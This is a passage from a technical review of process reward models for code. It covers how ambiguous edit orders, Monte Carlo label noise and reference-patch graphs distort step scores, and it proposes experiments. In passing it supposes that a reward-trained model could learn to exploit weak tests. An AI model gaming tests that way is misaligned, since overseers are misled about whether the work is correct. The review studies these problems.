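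For programs, the "first error" label is still useful for tracing a bug, because it identifies the edit that introduced the fault. Later edits aren't necessarily wrong, since the fault may have been fixed. A labeller could instead keep a list of open faults. Edit C adds a fault, D leaves the list unchanged, and A removes the fault. Each edit then has a meaningful label, and the finished program has no open faults.

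### Judging steps by the reference patch

*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) measures a coding agent's progress by what the agent has found out and done. Its method, P2T, starts from the reference patch, which is the fix a developer made. A language model works backwards from this patch and lists what someone would need to know or do before making it. A second model removes any item that reveals the fix. The remaining items form a process graph. Each node is either a fact about the code or a milestone, such as a script that reproduces the bug, a plan or an edit. Arrows show which nodes must come before others.

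Let F be the set of nodes that the agent could establish next, because it has already established everything they depend on. If a step establishes the nodes in N, its score is

|N| / |F| if every node in N is also in F, and 0 otherwise

In one example, a function in the Python project moto returned too many results because it ignored a filter. The reference patch changes one line in the code that reads the request. A model working alone tried to fix a deeper part of the program, spent about 100 more steps on it and broke an existing test. P2T replaced one of the model's steps with one that checked how a neighbouring function reads its filters. This established one of four available facts and scored 1/4. The model then found two more facts without further help, which scored 1/5 and 1/4 and brought the total to 0.70.

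Unlike a potential, this score doesn't telescope. An agent earns 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 ≈ 1.83 for finding three independent facts one at a time, but 1 for finding them all in one step. P2T limits the incentive to split the work by choosing the shortest stretch of steps that scores well enough.

The graph favours the patch's design to some extent. If the reference solution adds a parameter to `fetch`, the graph will include edits that add the parameter and pass it on. A run that sets the limit on the shared connection instead can't establish those nodes, however good its code is. This follows from P2T's instructions, which require the graph to cover every distinct change in the patch and its edits to reproduce the patch when combined.

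The bias is probably smaller than those instructions suggest. In the published count, about 83% of the nodes are facts about the code or its behaviour, and a developer would need many of them for any design. The final program also has to pass the tests but doesn't have to match the patch.

The researchers also measured how much of the graph agents covered without having seen it. Depending on the model, agents solved 10% or 19% of the issues in the fifth of runs with the lowest coverage, and 53% or 66% in the fifth with the highest. The correlation between coverage and success was about 0.36, so coverage accounts for about 13% of the variation in success. Some of the low-coverage successes may be good alternative designs, but others may reflect weak tests or facts that the checking model missed. These results don't show how many are good designs, and the moto example doesn't help because the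 alternative fix there was wrong.

A 32-billion-parameter model solved 39.6% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified after training on ordinary successful runs, and 50.4% after training on P2T's runs. With an equal number of P2T runs, it solved 42.4%, so most of the gain came from covering more issues. P2T was ahead by 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points in all eight comparisons with equal numbers of runs. Its judgement of steps therefore seems useful, but these scores don't measure whether the trained models became less likely to try other designs.

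Other labellers use the reference more cautiously. Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers the final answers but withheld reference solutions, to avoid favouring one path. The judge in *Orchard* sees a reference but is told not to grade the agent on matching it. The rubrics of Han and colleagues, by contrast, can encode one particular design, much as P2T does.

### What would settle the dispute

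A labeller can record both correctness and progress. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) describes a reward model that first predicts whether a mathematical step contains certain types of error, then uses those predictions to score how well the step leads towards the solution. P2T also combines a progress score with a check, which it applies only to steps it rewrites with help from the graph. A rewritten step may mention only files and names that the agent has already seen, and its claims must follow from what the agent has observed. Without this check, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 43.2% of the issues instead of 50.4%. Because the check covers only rewritten steps, this result mainly shows the harm done by leaked hints.

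A direct test would label the same program edits for both progress and correctness, then train one reward model on each set of labels. Each task should have at least two accepted designs. The sample should include many edits like the five above, because if the labels differ on only one edit in ten, a random sample could hide the effect. Researchers would then use each reward model to find faulty edits and to train a program-writing model.

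Correctness labels might be better for finding faults, while progress labels might lead to more working programs. A project could then use both for different jobs. If the advantage of progress labels disappeared under stricter tests, the model trained on them would have learned to exploit weak tests. If progress labels changed substantially when another model finished the programs, they would reflect that model more than the edits. It would count against correctness labels if a model trained on them kept making sound edits without finishing its programs.

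## What ambiguous labels do to a reward model

A reward model learns from thousands of labels, some of which conflict. Two labels for the same edit may disagree because a labeller made a mistake, or because several edits were right and each label named only one of them. More data helps only with the disagreements caused by mistakes.

### Mistakes and multiple right answers

Suppose labellers judge whether edit B is right after edit A, and each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. Now suppose the labels come from recordings of developers instead, and developers make B, C or D next equally often. B is then labelled correct only if the recorded developer chose it. The table shows how often B is labelled correct by majority vote.

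| Number of labels | Labels with 10% random error | Labels from recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 33% |
| 3 | 97% | 26% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 14% |

Adding labels makes the vote almost certainly right when errors are random, but more likely to be wrong when the labels come from recordings, even though every recording is accurate.

*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), a theoretical study, explains where the mistake comes from. A finished program shows that one answer is correct, but not whether the alternatives are. The study distinguishes such demonstrations from richer feedback, in which the learner sees every correct answer or can have its own proposals checked. Labels that give 1 to the recorded edit and 0 to the rest mark the other edits as wrong, which the recording doesn't show.

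Pooling labels from different standards has a similar effect. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) gives two handwritten reward schemes for coding agents. One rewards running tests between edits, while the other penalises tests and rewards submitting straight after the edits. The paper includes no model trained on either scheme. A reward model trained on an equal mix of both would learn little about whether to run tests, unless its input specified which scheme applied.

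### Scoring two correct orders of `fetch`

Take a scorer that learns to give 1 to the recorded next edit and 0 to all others. If developers make a certain edit next in a share q of the cases, the scorer's average loss for giving that edit the score s is

L(s) = −q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s)

This is lowest at s = q, so the score converges to the share. The table gives the resulting scores if the eight valid orders for `fetch` are equally likely.

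| Edits in place | Scores for the valid next edits |
|---|---|
| none | A 3/4, D 1/4 |
| A | B, C and D 1/3 each |
| D | A 1 |
| A and B | C and D 1/2 each |
| A and C | B and D 1/2 each |
| A and D | B and C 1/2 each |
| any three, including A | the remaining edit 1 |

Every edit in the table is correct, so a model that scored correctness would give each one a 1. If someone used the reward model to flag errors with a threshold of 0.5, it would flag every possible edit after A. Its scores are the same probabilities that limited the perfect predictor's match rate, but here they are used to judge other people's edits.

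Choosing between finished runs requires combining each run's step scores into one number. *VersaPRM* (2025) lists three methods: taking the minimum, the last score or the average. Multiplying the scores is another option.

| Order | Step scores | Average | Minimum | Last | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 3/4, 1/3, 1/2, 1 | 0.65 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/8 |
| D, A, B, C | 1/4, 1, 1/2, 1 | 0.69 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/8 |

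Both orders are valid and end in the same program, but D, A, B, C has the higher average and A, B, C, D has the higher minimum. Starting with the documentation, D, raises the average because A is then the only valid next edit and gets the full score. In general, averaging gives higher scores to runs that pass through states with few valid next edits.

The products are equal because each is the probability of the whole order, and the eight orders are equally likely. But products can't be compared across changes of different sizes. Any order of eight independent hunks scores 1/40,320. If a dataset stores A and B as one edit, there are only three valid orders for `fetch`, and each scores 1/3 instead of 1/8.

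Averaging also hides broken steps. In the order B, A, C, D, edit B scores 0. The state with only B in place never occurs in the training data, so the data doesn't determine the score for A there. If the scorer has learned that adding a missing parameter is good and gives A a score of 1, the average is 0.63, barely below the 0.65 for A, B, C, D. Taking the minimum or the product instead of the average gives B, A, C, D a score of 0.

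Such distortions may not show up when a reward model only picks the best of several runs. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trained models to score whole coding-agent runs, using test results as labels. Two early versions improved the selection of runs almost equally, by 4.7% and 4.5%. As rewards in reinforcement learning, however, one led to steady improvement and the other made training collapse. The version that led to steady improvement separated successful from failed runs more clearly, and its calibration error, the gap between its scores and the actual success rates, was about a third of the other's.

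The scorer for `fetch` is badly calibrated in this sense, since the valid edits it scores at 1/3 are all correct. Shum and colleagues found that calibration error was seven times as high with 500 training examples as with 100,000. But their labels had one right answer per run. Because `fetch` has several valid edits, more recordings of it would only bring the scores closer to 1/3.

### Noise and bias in Monte Carlo labels

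Monte Carlo labels don't compare an edit with a recording, so B, C and D can all score well after A. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) treats the quality of a partial solution as a hidden probability of success, q, which a few completions reveal only roughly. With K completions, the standard error of the estimate is

√(q(1 − q)/K)

With eight completions and a true success rate of 0.5, the standard error is 0.18, so labels of 3/8 and 5/8 are both common for the same state. Halving the error takes four times as many completions. A hard label marks a state "correct" if at least one completion works, so even a state from which the model succeeds only one time in ten has a 57% chance of being labeled "correct" after eight completions.

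A label based on comparing two estimates is affected by the noise in both. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, a study of test writing, labels a step positive if the success rate after it is at least 0.9 times the rate before it, with eight completions for each estimate. Since successes come in whole numbers, a step is labeled positive only if the count doesn't fall. A harmless step whose true success rate stays at 0.5 would therefore be labeled negative by chance about 40% of the time. A second language model then judged each step, and the study kept a run only if the two sets of labels agreed on every step. This probably removes many of the errors, but it also discards many usable runs.

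More completions would reduce this random noise, but they wouldn't remove the finishing model's bias toward certain edit orders. Suppose the model nearly always writes from top to bottom. After edit A, it completes the change to `fetch` 80% of the time. After D, which is at the bottom of the file, it often fails to go back and succeeds only 40% of the time. With 800 completions instead of eight, the standard error of D's score drops from about 0.17 to 0.017, but D still gets half the score of A. Such failures are plausible, since Diab's model with left-to-right training filled only 14% of the gaps in unfinished drafts.

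*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard Monte Carlo labels with human labels for steps in mathematical solutions, using seven models to finish the solutions. The labels matched the human ones on 61% to 67% of the steps, and stronger models didn't improve the match. A general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63%, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached 66%. A strong model can often repair a wrong step, so the wrong step gets a positive label.

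To correct this, they had a language model read each successful completion. A completion that explicitly fixed the step being labeled counted as a failure for that step. Agreement with the human labels rose to between 67% and 71%. In mathematics, it is usually clear whether a later line retracts an earlier one, but with code the judge would have to decide whether adding the parameter after edit B repairs a mistake or continues a plan. That depends on whether every intermediate program has to run.

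### FunPRM: one function, one step

*FunPRM* is the most fully reported attempt to build a process reward model specifically for code. Zhang and colleagues prompt the model that writes the programs to divide its code into functions, put the main function first and the helpers after it, and begin each function with a short description. Each function then counts as one step.

Zhang and colleagues start from Monte Carlo labels for partial programs and use the test results of finished programs to correct them. Every partial label gets its own adjustable correction, and training repeats three operations:

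1. Update the reward model once, using the corrected labels for partial programs.
2. Measure how well the updated model predicts the test results of finished programs.
3. Shift the corrections in the direction that would have improved those predictions.

The seven-billion-parameter reward model scores the code after each function, and the average of these scores determines which of eight candidate programs to submit. The table shows results on 131 recent LiveCodeBench problems, with OpenAI's 2025 model o4-mini writing the candidates.

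| How the program was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No selection | 77.1% |
| Skywork-PRM, which treats each line as a step | 78.1% |
| Outcome reward model | 79.4% |
| FunPRM without the function prompt | 80.1% |
| FunPRM without label correction | 80.2% |
| FunPRM | 80.9% |

FunPRM solves two more problems than the outcome model, and removing either of its parts lowers its total by one. The better evidence comes from four other program-writing models on two larger test sets, where FunPRM beat the outcome model in all eight comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.2 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from the prompt, which changes the candidate programs as well as the steps.

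The label correction addresses noise more than ambiguity. If a run makes edit B before edit A and the finished program passes, the test result gives no reason to lower the label of the broken state in between. The function prompt reduces ambiguity, but only by imposing a convention. Edits A and B both change `fetch`, so they would become one step, and the model couldn't judge them separately. Some of the hard problems had single-function solutions, for which a process reward model is no different from an outcome model.

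FunPRM's convention also conflicts with LintSeq's. FunPRM puts the main function before the helpers it calls, whereas LintSeq's histories never add a function after a call to it. Both orders can produce the same file, but a reward model trained on one kind of history would have few examples of the other in its training data.

The averaging may also penalise splitting a program into more functions. Suppose the model gives unfinished programs 0.6 and finished ones 0.9. A solution written as one function scores 0.9, while an equally good solution written as three functions scores 0.7, the average of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9.

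### Other reward models for code

Few alternatives are available. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) surveyed open reward models for code in September 2026 and found that most score only finished programs. The two it found that score steps, CodePRM and SWE-Shepherd, had no declared licence. CodePRM's steps are plans in ordinary language, and Zhang and colleagues argue that it can't score an unfinished program because it needs the results of running the code.

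Several research systems treat each line as a step, so a program can have hundreds of steps. *RM-RF* (2026) describes one system that labels each line by compiling altered versions of the code, and another that imitates the feedback a person gives while debugging. Edit order is hardly an issue for models that write from top to bottom, since they produce lines in only one order, but it becomes one when a model can move around the file.

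*RPM-MCTS* (Lin, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) doesn't use a trained reward model. It stores 82,923 steps from 11,038 correct solutions, each with its problem and the steps before it, and scores a new step by its similarity to the closest stored example. This avoids the averaging problem because B, C and D can all score highly after A if the collection contains a close example of each. But a valid approach that is missing from the collection will score badly.

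In *SWE-Shepherd*, Dihan and Khan (2026) score the actions of a coding agent, such as reading a file, making an edit or running a test. Their labels come from fixed rules. An action earns credit if it runs successfully, opens a relevant file, changes a target file or improves test results, and if it isn't a repetition. It also gets a discounted share of the credit for later actions. They train a reward model on more than 15,000 labelled actions, then use it to choose among candidate actions at each step.

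With a limit of 30 steps, the agent solved 57 of 100 real software issues without the reward model and 51 with it. It took fewer steps with the reward model (12.2 instead of 15.2), but the average cost per issue rose from $0.029 to $0.053. A difference of six issues could easily be chance, so the experiment is better evidence of no benefit than of harm. The labels are the likely reason. The average reward was 0.489 for solved issues and 0.482 for unsolved ones, so even a model that reproduced the labels perfectly would have learned little about what leads to a solution.

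Another result raises doubts about how much current step labels for code add. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one process reward model on mathematics and another on code, then used each to pick the best of eight programs. With candidates from a seven-billion-parameter model, the mathematics version did better on three of four programming benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench (22.6% against 18.7%). Both beat the 14.2% the program-writing model scored there in one attempt. The code labels came from a language model and may have been worse, but the comparison gives no sign that code-specific step labels were needed.

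### Labelling more than one edit as correct

The most direct remedy is to label every acceptable edit in a state 1. Both orders of `fetch` then score 1 at every step, and all four ways of combining the scores agree. This assumes that the labeller knows all of the acceptable edits. If B, C and D are all acceptable after A but the labeller includes only B and C, training still pushes D's score towards 0.

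A labeller who doesn't know the whole set can treat the missing edits as unlabelled. Liu and colleagues reason this way when they decline to call an order wrong just because their single recording lacks it. But a reward model can't learn from correct examples alone, since a model that scored every edit 1 would fit them perfectly.

One common correction assumes that the developer chose at random among the correct edits. If each correct edit had the same chance c of being chosen, the score learned from recordings would be c times the probability that the edit is correct, and dividing by c would remove the bias. This works after A, where c is 1/3 and the scores for B, C and D all rise to 1. It fails at the start, where A and D are both correct but A begins six of the eight valid orders and D only two. Dividing by a c of 1/2 gives D a score of 0.5 and A a score of 1.5, which is impossible for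 a probability.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) shows how badly such an assumption can fail. In one version of its counterexample, one rule allows ten answers to a question, another allows eleven, and they share only one, which the demonstrator always gives. A learner that assumes the demonstrator picks uniformly at random from the allowed answers will prefer the ten-answer rule, because it gives the observed answer a probability of 1/10 instead of 1/11. More demonstrations of the same answer strengthen that preference. If the eleven-answer rule is correct, nine of the ten answers the learner accepts are wrong.

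Running the program can supply the missing negative labels. If every state must run, edits B and C get 0 at the start and A and D get 1, without any recording. A labeller can also give 0 only to edits with clear evidence against them and leave the rest out of training.

Some labellers add another category. The instructions in *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) divide an agent's actions into critical, exploratory and noisy. An exploratory action isn't needed in the final path, but it changes what a competent agent should believe or do next. A temporary line that prints a variable could therefore be labelled exploratory. Labellers must also judge an action by the evidence available at the time, so a check isn't marked down if it later turns out to be redundant.

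GitHub avoids the choice differently. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, one of its training mixtures has 65,914 examples, including 2,347 where the developer's intention is unclear or ambiguous. The correct output for all 2,347 is no edit. This suits a tool that would otherwise interrupt someone, but a model working alone can't stop whenever several edits are equally good, because that happens at almost every step.

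### Changing what the scores are compared with

Another remedy leaves the labels alone and adds up the probabilities of all the orders that lead to the same program, which is too hard to compute for many models. If the probability of the next edit e depends only on the current state, though, there is no need to list every order. The probability P of reaching a state s is

P(s) = Σ P(s′) · p(e | s′)

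where the sum covers every state s′ that is one edit e away from s. The state with A and D in place gets 3/4 × 1/3 from the route through A and 1/4 × 1 from the route through D, or 1/2 in total. With eight independent hunks, this takes 256 states instead of 40,320 orders. The sum treats every order of the same edits alike, but it can't tell anyone which edit in a failed run was wrong. It also assumes that earlier edits don't affect the next one except through the code they leave behind, which Zhao and colleagues' two histories with identical code contradict.

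Comparing edits only with others from the same state, as GraphGPO does, keeps the separate scores. After A, the three valid edits tie at 1/3, and an edit that nobody makes scores 0. This removes the misleading comparison between the orders A, B, C, D and D, A, B, C, because the scorer never compares an edit made after A with one made after D. But it still scores A above D at the start. The rubric instructions in *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a study of predicting whether an agent's run will succeed, come closer to solving this. They call for criteria that distinguish between continuations of the same unfinished run, and forbid rewarding an approach just because most continuations share it.

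Comparing candidate actions from the same state also can't make up for poor labels. SWE-Shepherd does this, and it didn't help the agent solve more issues.

Methods for cleaning noisy labels can make ambiguity worse. Xie and colleagues designed one such method for labels that are mostly right. After correcting their Monte Carlo labels, they train a reward model and replace any label that differs from the model's prediction by more than a threshold. On their mathematics data, the two corrections together raised the F1 score for finding errors from 30.4 to 57.4.

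Suppose someone applied this method to the recordings of `fetch`, with a threshold of 0.5. After A, the model scores B at 1/3. The labels of 1 for B are correct, but they are in the minority, so they differ from the score by 2/3 and the method replaces them with 1/3. The labels of 0 differ by only 1/3 and stay. The average label for B is now 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and retraining lowers the score to match.

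Filtering by agreement carries a similar risk. Chen, Wang and colleagues keep a step only if several language models agree on where the error is. This removes mistakes that only one model makes. But if the models share a bias, they may all reject an unusual but valid edit, and if they disagree about the edit, it is left out of the reward model's training data.

A search can also reduce the harm from misleading scores by keeping low-scoring candidates for longer. The method in *Keep the Lineages Alive* develops 16 partial texts at once, and periodically copies the promising ones and drops others. It keeps every candidate's weight at no less than 1/16 of the best candidate's, and uses a gentler copying rule. An outcome reward model for code then picks among the finished programs. On HumanEval, this raised the share of problems solved from 48.2% to 56.1% for one program-writing model and from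 48.8% to 67.1% for another. On MBPP, the gains were only 0.8 and 2.3 points. The weights came from the writing model's own confidence, so the experiment didn't test the method with a process reward model's scores. The method also depends on a good outcome reward model, because it keeps bad candidates as well as good ones.

### An experiment that nobody has reported

No one appears to have published an experiment training reward models on different edit orders for the same finished programs, so the predictions for `fetch` are based on arithmetic and evidence from related tasks.

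The closest experiments train models that write programs. Piterbarg and colleagues compared random edits with linter-guided ones, but the two differed in decomposition as well as order. *AutoIndexer* gave copies of one eight-billion-parameter model the same amount of further training, either on ordinary left-to-right text or on random chains of edits. On HumanEval, the edit-trained model scored 59.2% without instructions, against 51.2% for the left-to-right model, and 79.3% with instructions, against 81.1%. On MBPP, it scored 65.8% against 67.6%. A model can evidently learn from arbitrary orders without losing much ability to write code.

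*Diffusion On Syntax Trees For Program Synthesis* (2024) compares two ways of labelling the path back to a target program after random changes. One label undoes the latest change, and the other comes from a computed path that avoids unnecessary detours. The computed path worked better, especially when the model had few steps, but both eventually performed about equally well. This is mildly encouraging for noisy labels, but a model that writes programs can recover from a poor step, while a reward model's errors carry over to any model trained with it.

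*CRoS* (2026) bases a reward on the order of steps in a model's written reasoning. It shuffles the steps and gives a larger reward when the original answer's probability drops more. Scoring code this way would give independent edits little reward, because their order doesn't matter.

A direct experiment would start with several thousand finished programs with tests and list the valid edit orders for each. Researchers could then train one reward model on a fixed order, another on one randomly chosen order per program, and a third on the full set of valid edits in each state. The training data for all three should include the same program states equally often, or differences in coverage could be mistaken for effects of the labels. Each model would then score several valid orders for programs not used in training, along with copies containing a planted fault.

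The researchers should also vary the amount of data. If the score differences between valid orders of the same program shrink as the dataset grows, random error was the main cause. If the scores settle near the values predicted from the number of choices, such as 0.65 and 0.69 for the two orders of `fetch`, the cause is that the labels allow only one right answer.
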